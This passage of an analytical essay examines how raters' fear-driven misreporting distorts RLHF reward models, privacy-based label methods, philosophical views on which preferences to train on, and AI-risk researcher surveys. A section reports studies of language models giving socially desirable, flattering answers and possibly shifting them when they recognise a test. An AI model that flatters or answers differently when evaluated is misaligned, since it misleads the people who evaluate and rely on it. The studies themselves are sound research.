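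How much this matters depends on how many raters misbehave. Suppose 70% of raters privately prefer the blunt reply, but fear of a reviewer lowers the recorded share to 60%. If the labels are untraceable and 10% of raters click at random, the recorded share is 68%. It would fall to the same 60% if half of the raters clicked at random, or if a quarter picked the reply they like less. Firms could limit the damage by making labels untraceable only for sensitive batches and checking the same raters' diligence on traceable work such as code.

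Firms could also stop paying for agreement on questions of value. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that agreement is a sensible check when raters apply the developer's judgement or report facts, but not when they are supposed to represent a population, because people with different values should disagree. Firms that dropped the check would lose a cheap way to spot carelessness. They could repeat some comparisons and look for contradictions, but data from Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that sincere raters often contradict themselves, and a rater who always gives the safe answer would pass.

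A fair appeals process might reduce raters' fear of penalties with fewer drawbacks. Translated, one of the vendors for HelpSteer3-Preference, lets annotators challenge bad reviews and disciplinary decisions. However, reviewers have to spend time on appeals, and a rater who doesn't trust the process will still give the answers that seem safe.

Firms could also ask raters two questions instead of one. Coyne notes that "Which best fits company policy?" invites raters to apply the developer's standards, while asking which output they prefer can leave the judgement to them. A rater who likes a mild joke about religion could then mark it as against the rules and still say they prefer it. Reviewers could still check the policy answer against gold labels.

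The second question would add time to every comparison, and raters might copy their first answer if they feared a reviewer. The firm would need to keep the preference answers untraceable and leave them out of performance scores. It then couldn't tell a rater with unusual tastes from one who hadn't read the replies.

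## How misreported labels change a reward model

The harm misreporting does to a trained model depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the wrong ones lean the same way. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why. A developer with plenty of labels can use it to work backwards from the shares of raters choosing responses A and B to the difference between their scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

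If 40% of raters choose A, the difference is ln(0.40 / 0.60), or −0.41, and the reward model ranks B higher.

Now let A be a diplomatic reply and B a blunt one, and assume raters think A is the safer choice. Call the share who truly prefer A p, and the share of B's supporters who report A anyway f. If nobody misreports in the other direction, the share of labels favouring A is:

observed share = p + (1 − p) × f

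If p = 0.40 and f = 0.25, then 40 out of 100 raters prefer A and report it, and 15 of the other 60 also report preferring A. The observed share is 55%, the score difference becomes +0.20, and the reward model wrongly ranks A higher. Training then pushes the language model towards the reply that most raters like less, even though 85 of the 100 labels were sincere.

Misreporting can also distort training without reversing a ranking. If 60% truly prefer A, the same f raises the observed share to 70% and the score difference from 0.41 to 0.85, so the reward model favours diplomacy about twice as strongly as it should.

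### Errors that don't lean one way

Careless errors do much less harm. If every rater has a 25% chance of pressing the wrong button, 10 of A's 40 supporters record B and 15 of B's 60 supporters record A. The observed share is 45%, so B still wins, though the score difference shrinks from −0.41 to −0.20. For any error rate e:

observed share = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

As long as e is below one half, the observed majority is on the same side as the true one.

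Reward models can tolerate a lot of random label noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The results still followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely. The noise came from the Bradley–Terry formula, which never makes the worse response more likely to be chosen than the better one.

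Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a suitable training method can learn the right order of replies even when raters wrongly choose "first" more often than they wrongly choose "second", or the reverse, provided both error rates are below one half. Their proof assumes that these rates depend on which label is correct, not on what the replies say.

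For example, a quarter of the raters who prefer the second reply might record the first. The diplomatic reply then gets 55% of the labels when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. A developer who uses each order half the time gets 42.5%, which preserves the ranking. Fear of a reviewer produces 55% in both orders, because the safe reply is safe in either position. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of a rater who always favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's. Changing the order wouldn't remove that bias either, because it doesn't depend on position.

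### Why more labels don't help

When misreporting changes which reply gets the majority, collecting more labels makes the wrong ranking more likely. If 40% of labelers prefer the diplomatic reply but 55% say they do, a developer with 101 labels has about an 84% chance of recording a majority for it. With 1,001 labels, the chance is about 99.9%.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove a more general result. They assume an adversary inspects the labels and changes up to a fixed share of them, then calculate a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. Part of this limit shrinks as the number of labels grows, but the part due to the adversary doesn't. Frightened raters should do less damage than an adversary who picks the most harmful labels to change, but if they falsify 15 labels in every 100,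 buying more labels from them won't lower that proportion.

Nor can the developer work out p and f from the labels. All of these combinations produce an observed share of 55%:

| Truly prefer the diplomatic reply (p) | Supporters of the blunt reply who misreport (f) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 50% |

There are two unknowns and only one observed number. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) states a broader version of the problem in its title. (The Bayes classifier is the best possible rule for predicting the true label.)

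*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) shows that recovery is possible under two extra assumptions, that most recorded labels are correct and that the two true classes are sufficiently distinct. Distinctness means, roughly, that neither class is a mixture that contains the other.

A labelling firm could try something similar with comparisons where it knows that almost nobody prefers the diplomatic reply. If 25% of the labels favoured that reply anyway, f would be about 25%. But this estimate would apply to other comparisons only if raters felt the same pressure there, and a rater who worries about jokes on religion may not worry about restaurant tips.

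### The tipping point

A developer who can't measure f can still calculate how large it would have to be to overturn a result. If raters are evenly divided in private, the observed share for the safe reply is 0.5 + 0.5f. An observed majority of s therefore hides a true minority whenever:

f > 2s − 1

If 55% of raters report preferring one reply, that majority is wrong if more than 10% of the raters who actually prefer the other reply misreport their preference. The threshold is 40% for a reported majority of 70%, and 80% for a reported majority of 90%.

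Some people may misreport in the other direction. If a share g of the safe reply's supporters report preferring the other reply, the condition becomes f − g > 2s − 1, assuming f + g < 1. Careless errors make f and g equal, so they can never meet this condition.

Developers should report this tipping point alongside their results on sensitive subjects. It is easy to calculate, and it shows readers which results depend on raters being candid. Since many comparisons receive only a few labels, developers would have to pool similar comparisons, such as all those between a blunt reply and a diplomatic one.

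They should also allow for chance. If 70% of 50 raters choose the safe reply, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 83%, and the tipping point at the lower end is only 15%. The check is unnecessary when most raters choose the riskier reply, because pressure towards the safe reply can't have created that majority.

The evidence from other fields suggested a bias of 5 to 15 percentage points on sensitive comparisons. If raters have a similar bias, an observed majority of 65% or more for the safe reply is probably genuine, but a majority of 55% could easily be false.

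### Adding noise on purpose

Some privacy researchers deliberately add errors to preference labels. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, apply Warner's randomized response to each label before the developer sees it. A chance device keeps the label with the following probability and otherwise flips it:

probability of keeping the label = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

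The number ε controls the amount of privacy. At ε = 0 the recorded label is a coin toss, and at ε = 1.1 the device keeps 75% of labels. The method satisfies differential privacy, which here means that changing a rater's true answer changes the probability of any recorded label by a factor of at most e^ε (about 3 when ε = 1.1). More recent work, including *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), uses the same rule.

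Because the developer knows how often the device flips labels, they can correct for it in the loss function, which measures how badly a reward model fits the labels. Suppose a label is 1 if it favours A and 0 if it favours B. With a device that keeps 75% of labels, the correction that Zhou and colleagues use replaces each recorded 1 with 1.5 and each recorded 0 with −0.5. The averages then come out right:

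true label of 1: 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 1

true label of 0: 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × (−0.5) = 0

Protecting privacy this way makes the reward model less precise. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the bound on its error grows by a factor of (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1). At ε = 1.1 the factor is about 2, so a developer needs about four times as many labels for the same precision. Privacy is much stronger at ε = 0.1, but the developer needs about 400 times as many labels.

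This correction removes only the noise that the device added. If fear has raised support for the diplomatic reply from 40% to 55%, the device lowers the recorded share to 52.5%, and the correction restores it to 55%. Randomized response would improve the ranking only if the added privacy made raters more candid. If that privacy reduced f from 25% to 5%, for example, the corrected share would be 43%, and the blunt reply would rank higher.

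Nobody appears to have tested whether randomized response makes raters more candid. Chowdhury and colleagues ran simulations on synthetic data, without human raters. In surveys that use randomized response, some respondents don't follow the instructions. If raters did the same, they would add an unknown amount of noise to the labels.

#### Who adds the noise, and when

A rater who gives many labels is also harder to protect. After randomized response changes some labels, someone who prefers the blunt reply in 20 similar comparisons would have about 15 blunt choices on record, compared with about 5 for a colleague with the opposite taste. A reviewer could probably tell the two raters apart. According to *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), protecting a rater's whole record with randomized response makes the estimation error grow with the square root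 of the number of labels they give.

Chowdhury and colleagues also study an arrangement that loses less accuracy, in which a trusted organisation collects the honest labels and adds noise only once, while fitting the reward model. This protects raters from outsiders who study the finished model, but it doesn't help a rater who fears the organisation collecting the labels.

Zhou and colleagues find that altering labels after the device has added noise can do more harm than altering them before. With a 75% device, the correction doubles any shift made after the noise is added, so a vendor who moved the recorded share by 10 points would move the corrected share by 20. Fear influences raters before they use the device, so the correction doesn't magnify the effect of fear.

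### Socially desirable answers from language models

Language models also tend to give answers that people approve of. This is socially desirable responding, but calling it preference falsification would require evidence that a model has a different private answer.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item personality questionnaire to several models of the time. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at once instead of one, its scores moved towards the desirable end by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. It seemed more agreeable and conscientious, for example, and less neurotic. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey from only five questions more than 90% of the time.

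Later models still have flattering profiles. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, while people averaged 3.55 and 3.04. Its extraversion score was about the same as people's. These averages don't show whether GPT-5 changes its answers when it recognises a test.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play 50 invented people. They told the models to answer honestly, and then to try to make a very good impression. On ordinary rating scales, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction. When the models had to choose between two equally flattering statements, only 4 of the 45 did. The ratings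 show that models can identify which answers look good, but not how often they favour those answers without instructions.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked four older models to answer as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the models gave healthier answers when shown all the questions together than when shown each one alone. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. But the general population averages about 3, so the "desirable" answers were also more realistic. O'Malley notes that the longer prompt may have changed the answers for reasons unrelated to evaluation.

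#### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents can compare the results with answers from real people. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models answer questions from a 2020 American election survey as 5,441 invented respondents. The models chose socially approved answers more often than the real respondents did.

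Asking the models to be sincere didn't reliably help. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, narrowed the gap for two of the three models. But on every question with a clearly approved answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so the models' answers may reflect a political bias rather than a bias toward socially approved answers. The real respondents may also have misreported their views, in which case matching their answers more closely would mean copying the misreporting.

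### Did raters' labels cause this?

A reward model fitted to falsified labels could teach a language model to prefer safe answers, but so could many other parts of training. Language models learn from text in which people describe themselves favourably. Developers then train them on example answers, written rules and other models' judgements. Raters may also sincerely prefer tactful replies, in which case accurate labels would teach tact.

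Comparing models before and after this later training narrows the possibilities a little. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked people and eleven models to judge invented situations, such as whether a landlord would invite someone to view a property. On a five-point scale, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. Llama 70B rated them 0.18 points lower than men before it was trained to follow instructions, but 0.05 points higher afterward.

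Mistral 7B doesn't fit this pattern. It rated trans women 0.17 points higher before instruction training and 0.15 higher afterwards. All eleven models leaned towards stereotypes overall in a separate test with ambiguous questions, so a favourable rating in one task doesn't show that a model is free of prejudice. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger approved responses learned in later training, but acknowledge they haven't proved it.

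Even a perfect before-and-after comparison would combine the effects of sincere labels, falsified labels and everything else in later training. To isolate the effect of falsification, a developer could run an experiment that gives some raters more privacy than others, train a separate model on each group's labels and compare the results. No published study appears to have done this.

### When models replace raters

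Developers increasingly use language models to produce preference labels. A model does not risk losing pay over its labels, but it can still favour approved answers, and its errors may be more uniform than those of a team of raters.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models as annotators of social media posts. According to the human labels, 67.5% of one set of posts opposed abortion. Zephyr labelled 27.9% of the set that way, and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9%. All three models labelled too many posts as neutral.

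The models erred in opposite directions on hateful and offensive language. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive posts, while Mistral labelled 60% of the harmless posts in the hate speech set as hateful. Zephyr correctly estimated that 43% of the posts in that set were hateful, but only because it flagged as many harmless posts as it missed hateful ones. Telling the models to consider safety and fairness didn't reliably help, and it lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion to 37.1%. Larger models may do better, but a developer would have to check them the same way.

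A model that labels data can also exaggerate a majority. If 55% of its training labels favoured the diplomatic reply, and it always picks the reply with the higher score, it will pick the diplomatic reply every time. In the earlier example, 40% true support becomes 55% in the raters' labels and 100% in the model's. Developers can avoid the rise from 55% to 100% by recording the model's probability instead of its choice, but the false majority of 55% would remain.

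*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates labels from a biased model by adding a bias of adjustable strength to the true preferences. If the bias is unrelated to the true preferences and equally strong, geometry implies that the model will get about a quarter of the labels wrong. As with frightened raters, the errors all favour the same kind of response, so collecting more labels from the same model won't cancel them out.

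Kotte recommends checking a model against a sample of human labels before relying on it, and counting each type of error separately. For sensitive preferences, the sample has to come from raters who have good reason to believe their answers are private. Otherwise, a model will look accurate when it copies their misreporting and wrong when it predicts what they privately think.

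## Whether a model should learn private or public preferences

Checking a model against what raters privately think makes sense only if their private answers are the right ones to train on. The usual reasoning is simple:

1. An aligned model does what people want.
2. People's private answers show what they want.
3. Pressure that changes the labels therefore trains the model to do something else.

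Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a colleague who stammers, and it generates one reply that is cruel but very funny and another that is kind but dull. Out of 100 raters, 70 privately enjoy the cruel joke more, but only 30 label it as the better reply. Many developers would be relieved to have lost those 40 honest labels, though the reasoning above implies that they should want them back.

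### More than one private preference

The 40 raters may not have hidden anything, because a person can enjoy a joke and still think a chatbot shouldn't tell it. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi argues that everyone has two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide people's everyday behaviour and favour themselves, their family and their friends. Moral preferences give everyone's interests equal weight, and guide people only when they make themselves think impartially. A rater might laugh because of a personal preference and choose a label because of a moral one, and both would be sincere.

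The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, thinks that collective decisions bring out people's more public-spirited preferences. Observers of village meetings in Thailand, for example, found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because they gave more weight to the community as the meeting went on. Goodin also points out that a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters lose little by voting on principle. Similarly, a single label almost never decides what a model learns, so an annotator loses little by marking down a cruel joke on principle.

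Making labels untraceable can help show whether raters acted on principle or out of fear. If 32 of the 100 raters then choose the cruel joke, almost all of the 40 were applying their own standard. If 65 choose it, most of the 40 were afraid of the reviewer.

### Hasty answers and second thoughts

Private answers can also be careless. Harsanyi distinguishes people's manifest preferences, which their behaviour reveals, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. His later *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of a man with pneumonia who wants an ineffective drug because he wrongly thinks it is the best one. A rater who shared this mistake would prefer a reply that recommended the wrong drug, in private as much as in public.

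It is less clear that developers should correct preferences that don't depend on a mistake about how to get something else. Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, asks what good it does a person to satisfy a preference they would have after careful thought if doing so frustrates the one they actually have. Regan objects to the answer that people enjoy life more when they act on considered preferences, because such preferences may be harder to satisfy and because this answer makes enjoyment the goal instead of satisfying preferences. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that Harsanyi's theory becomes inconsistent, and potentially hostile to liberty, when it excludes choices made rashly or in strong excitement.

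Regan's objection has less force when people already want to change. Harsanyi argues that a drug addict who has decided after careful reflection to quit, and shows it by seeking medical help, really prefers to quit, even if they keep using. Similarly, some raters may laugh at jokes about stammering and wish they didn't. A developer who gave them a kinder chatbot would satisfy a preference they already have. But other raters may be happy with their sense of humour, and the developer can't tell from the labels which raters want to change.

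### When an audience improves what people say

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the political theorist Jon Elster gives a reason to think an audience can sometimes improve people's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Publicity* (2005) refers to Elster's argument from "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

Elster starts by distinguishing shoppers, who choose between things that mostly affect themselves, from citizens, who choose between policies that also affect others. Other people have little reason to object to a shopper's choice, but they may reasonably object if spite or selfishness decides a policy. Preference labels can resemble either kind of choice. The length of a pasta recipe matters mainly to the person reading it, while a joke about a colleague may also affect the colleague if they hear it.

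People in a public debate can't expect to persuade others by saying that they themselves would benefit from a policy, so they have to appeal to the common good. They may not mean it at first, but according to a view that Elster associates with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they eventually come to hold the preferences they were faking. A rater who has to explain why the joke is unacceptable might begin by copying the guidelines, then think about what it is like to stammer, and end up agreeing with the guidelines.

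Elster is largely sympathetic to this view but lists several objections. People may change their minds just because they see which way the majority is leaning, and Elster would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it. Members of a group can also reinforce each other's mistakes, whereas selfish private preferences may partly cancel out. People also tend to favour theories of the common good that suit their own interests. For example, managers at a labelling firm might sincerely believe that the public needs milder chatbots, when milder chatbots also bring the firm fewer complaints.

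Even a faked preference that becomes real may not deserve much weight. Harsanyi calls a preference "spurious" if people pretend to have it because it seems fashionable, and eventually convince themselves that they do. Elster likewise warns that people who change their preferences only to match what they have been saying haven't become more autonomous. The weight a rater's new preference deserves depends largely on whether they changed their mind because of a good argument or because pretending had become uncomfortable.

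Most raters don't take part in a debate. They guess what a reviewer wants and may never hear the reasons for it. An audience that can punish people may also make their answers less honest but no more thoughtful. In France's National Assembly in 1789, radical delegates insisted on roll-call votes, which let people circulate lists of the radicals' opponents in Paris. Many members voted against their convictions out of fear.

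Elster assumes that public discussion ends in something like a secret ballot, so that people don't have to vote against their real preferences. A labelling firm could likewise let raters discuss a sensitive comparison and then collect labels that can't be traced to them. If it also collected such labels before the discussion, the difference between the two sets would show how much the discussion had changed the raters' minds. Some raters might still have changed their minds only to agree with the majority.

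### Preferences that may deserve no weight

Harsanyi would ignore some preferences, including those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if people held them after careful thought. He would still count those people's other preferences. He thought we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt someone else.

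Excluding these preferences can change which rule comes out best. To compare two moral rules, Harsanyi asks which one a person would choose to live under if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Suppose that nine people each gain 1 point of enjoyment from a cruel joke and its target loses 5 points. The average effect is:

(9 × 1 − 5) / 10 = +0.4

By this test, the chatbot should tell the joke. But if the nine people enjoy the target's humiliation, Harsanyi would leave out their enjoyment, and the average would fall to −0.5. If they laugh at clever wordplay and wish the target no harm, their enjoyment still counts. The developer would need to know why people laughed, which a preference label doesn't record.

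Goodin describes two ways to stop nasty preferences from deciding an outcome. An output filter rules out certain results however many people want them, as a constitutional right does. An input filter leaves out certain preferences before anyone adds them up, which Goodin calls laundering preferences. An AI company could use an output filter by blocking cruel jokes about real people, or an input filter by removing labels that reward cruelty before fitting the reward model. Goodin prefers input filters because officially counting a wish to humiliate people disrespects them, even if the wish is never granted.

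Goodin tries to justify this filtering without appealing to anything beyond people's own preferences, and gives five possible grounds:

- People may have chosen without enough information, so that their choice doesn't reflect what they prefer.
- They may agree to give up a preference if others do the same. For example, one person might give up jokes about stammering if another gives up jokes about weight.
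- They may wish they didn't have the preference.
- It may conflict with something more central to their plans, as when a driver who needs to stay healthy refuses to wear a seat belt.
- We may be adding up preferences out of sympathy for people, in which case it makes little sense to include a wish to make them suffer.

These grounds don't justify every exclusion people might want. Someone might calmly believe that people who stammer deserve mockery, have no wish to think otherwise, and refuse any deal to give up that view. Goodin accepted that more thorough filtering may require ideals from outside people's preferences. Harsanyi admitted that philosophers still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

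Whoever excludes preferences therefore needs a standard of their own for deciding which ones count, and could abuse it. If envy doesn't count, a company that opposes higher taxes could dismiss support for them as envy. Elster mentions a similar objection, that people seeking power would misuse any institution set up to remove bad preferences.

Publishing the standard would make abuse harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Immanuel Kant's principle that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the rule behind it is incompatible with being made public. By analogy, a company that can't risk revealing which preferences it discards should doubt that it is right to discard them. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the standard was fair, and some details could reasonably stay secret, just as police who openly oppose organised crime don't have to announce the date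 of a raid.

Raters' fear of reviewers also keeps some preferences out of the data, but without any published standard. It may remove some enjoyment of cruelty, but it can equally remove a liking for blunt advice or an unpopular opinion about immigration. A developer who wants to exclude cruelty would do better to exclude it openly.

### What hidden preferences cost

Kuran argues for bringing private preferences into the open because hiding them can preserve arrangements that few people want. *Private Truths, Public Lies* applies this argument to communism and India's caste system, among other examples. People who hide an opinion usually also keep quiet about the facts and arguments behind it, so others may sincerely accept an arrangement because they have never heard a good case against it.

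Chatbots could make this worse. If raters mark down every argument for reducing immigration, the trained model may seldom present one, and its users will see such arguments less often. Some of those users may later become raters. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

A company can accept Kuran's argument and still forbid its chatbot to tell a cruel joke that most raters privately see nothing wrong with. But its managers should know that they are relying on their own judgement, without the raters' support. Developers therefore have a reason to collect private answers even if they don't intend to train on them.

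### Three possible targets

A developer could train a model on what people enjoy, what they endorse on reflection, or what they think a public rule should allow. Each target needs its own question. With invented results, the answers about the cruel joke might look like this:

| Target | Question | How to ask it | Share favouring or allowing the cruel joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Which joke did you find funnier? | In private, straight after reading | 70% |
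| Reflective endorsement | After thinking about who might hear it, which joke would you want the chatbot to tell? | In private, with time to consider reasons | 35% |
| Public rule | Should a chatbot that anyone can use be allowed to tell jokes like this on request? | By secret vote, after open discussion | 60% |

One person could laugh at the cruel joke, wish the chatbot had told the kind one, and think it should be allowed to tell either. All three answers can be true at once.

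The usual question, "Which reply is better?", doesn't specify which of these things raters should judge. If half of them take it to mean "funnier", the other half take it to mean "what I would want the chatbot to say", and all of them answer honestly, the cruel joke will get (70 + 35) / 2, or 52.5%, of the labels. The reward model will then score the cruel joke higher, although 65% of raters would reject it on reflection.

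The best target depends on who a reply affects. Enjoyment is a reasonable guide to the length of a recipe or the style of a bedtime story. What people endorse on reflection is a better guide to flattery, which they may enjoy and later regret. When a reply could hurt someone other than the user, the developer also needs a public rule, and those at risk should have a say in it.

Fear of a reviewer distorts the answers to all three questions. People underreport what they enjoy, give answers shaped by fear rather than reflection, and can hide their disagreement about what a rule should allow. The original argument is right to treat this pressure as a problem, even though a model shouldn't always learn people's first private reaction.

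### Why probabilities are different

This dispute doesn't arise in surveys of AI researchers about the probability of a catastrophe. Those surveys aim to find out what the researchers believe, so a researcher who understates the risk to sound responsible has given a wrong answer.

Harsanyi's reason for ignoring malicious preferences doesn't apply to expert surveys either. A researcher might give a high estimate partly out of resentment towards a former employer. That could be a reason to doubt the estimate's accuracy, but if the researcher believes it, the survey should record it. Discussion might also improve researchers' estimates, and the organisers would then want to know what each researcher privately believed afterwards.

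## What AI risk surveys show about hidden opinion

No published survey appears to have tested whether AI researchers give different estimates of catastrophic risk when they have more privacy. Survey organisers have worried much more about who takes part than about whether respondents are candid. Readers can still use the published figures to work out how much misreporting would overturn the main results.

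### Whom the surveys asked

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues emailed private survey links to published AI researchers and promised to anonymise the results. About 1,300 people answered the general version of the extinction question, and their median answer was 5%. Another 650 or so answered a version limited to the next 100 years, also with a median of 5%. A third group of about 650 answered a version about humans failing to control AI, and their median was 10%.

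Respondents disagreed a lot, which these medians don't show. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but doesn't seem to have published the results, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

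*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports the University College London survey that found little concern about existential risk. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, and offered no payment. About 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (11%), followed by misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

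This doesn't contradict the 5% median. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction, and is almost certain that AI will flood elections with fake videos, could reasonably name the videos. O'Donovan and colleagues also put worries about alignment and control (4%) in a separate category from existential risk. They object to asking for probabilities because it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. But their own question makes it easy for someone afraid of sounding alarmist to leave out an embarrassing fear and name another sincere worry instead.

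Several smaller surveys used other questions. Grace and colleagues summarise a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey of researchers who work on language, and a 2022 forecasting tournament. In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

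People who already work on AI safety give much higher figures. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, who included leaders of the AI safety community. The published figures cover only the 59 who agreed to share their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the highest estimates, which came from an audience at Harvard University that had chosen to attend an event on AI risk.

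| Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 524 machine learning authors, 2019 (20% of those invited) | Chance that the long-run outcome of advanced AI is "extremely bad" | Median 2% |
| 44 people working on long-term AI risk, 2021 (about 38%) | Chance that the future loses much of its value, asked in two ways | Medians 20% and 30% |
| 327 language researchers, 2022 (5% of the target group) | Is it plausible that AI decisions cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
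| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 2,778 AI authors, 2023 (15%) | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, asked in three ways | Medians 5%, 5% and 10% |
| 4,260 AI authors, 2024 (4%) | Biggest single worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| 59 attendees at an existential risk summit, 2026 | Chance of extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
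| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | Median between 40% and 60% |

Both groups could be answering candidly despite the gap between 5% and 25%. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone have more reason to take a job trying to prevent it. They may also have studied the arguments more closely, or have talked mostly to each other.

### What the Expert Survey's defenders have shown

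AI Impacts has defended the Expert Survey against the charge that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI still gave a median answer of 5%.

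Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of people who did and didn't respond. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which matters because their answers could offend the AI companies they work for. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to say why. Only 12 replied, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

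Eliminating non-response bias would not ensure that a survey records people's real opinions. Even if every AI researcher in the world took part, the results would be wrong if some of them reported a 2% risk while believing it was 20%. A high completion rate doesn't solve this either, because a nervous respondent can finish the survey by giving a safe answer to every question.

Some of the evidence bears indirectly on candour. Industry and university respondents both gave a median probability of 5% for extinction. If pressure from employers were greatly lowering industry answers, the medians would match only if industry researchers were privately more worried than academics, by about enough to cancel the effect. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence.

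The survey's results over time also count against widespread hidden worry. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, prominent scientists signed two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI, which should have made concern more respectable. If many researchers had been hiding high estimates, some should have felt free to report them. Instead, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The second round invited authors from four more publication venues, but their opinions were similar to those of authors from the original two. Private worry could have fallen while candour increased, though there is no evidence of this in the data.

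Support for slowing AI was higher in a recent survey than in 2023, but the increase is poor evidence that researchers have become more candid. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said that faster progress would. In the survey Sandle described in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, and three years of rapid progress could easily have changed people's minds.

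### How much misreporting would move the median?

Nobody knows how many researchers understate their estimates, but a simple bound shows how much it matters. Suppose that at most 10% of respondents do. By definition, 60% of the reported answers are at or below the 60th percentile. Even if every person who understates is in that 60%, the remaining 50% of respondents privately hold a figure at least as low as the 60th percentile. The true median therefore can't be higher than that. In general, if at most m% of respondents understate:

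true median ≤ (50 + m)th percentile of the reported answers

The bound holds no matter how much people understate or how many others overstate. Similarly, if at most m% overstate, the true median is at least the (50 − m)th percentile of the reported answers.

Grace and colleagues published the share of respondents who gave 10% or more on each question. On the general question, 47% did, so 53% gave less than 10%. If no more than about 3% of respondents understated their estimates, at least half of all respondents must privately hold an estimate below 10%.

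| Question | Gave 10% or more | Share who could understate with the true median still below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 38% | Up to about 12% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 41% | Up to about 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment at any time | 47% | Up to about 3% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through failure to control AI | 51% | None, because the reported median is already 10% |

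The evidence from other fields suggested an average bias of 0 to 5 percentage points, in either direction, for a confidential survey of AI researchers. If respondents to the general question understated the risk by that much, the true share who think it is at least 10% is between 47% and 52%. At the top of that range, the median, which is the most quoted number in the field, would be 10% instead of 5%. A fairly ordinary amount of misreporting could therefore double the median, but this would exaggerate the change in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers and a median that rises above 5% will probably be 10%.

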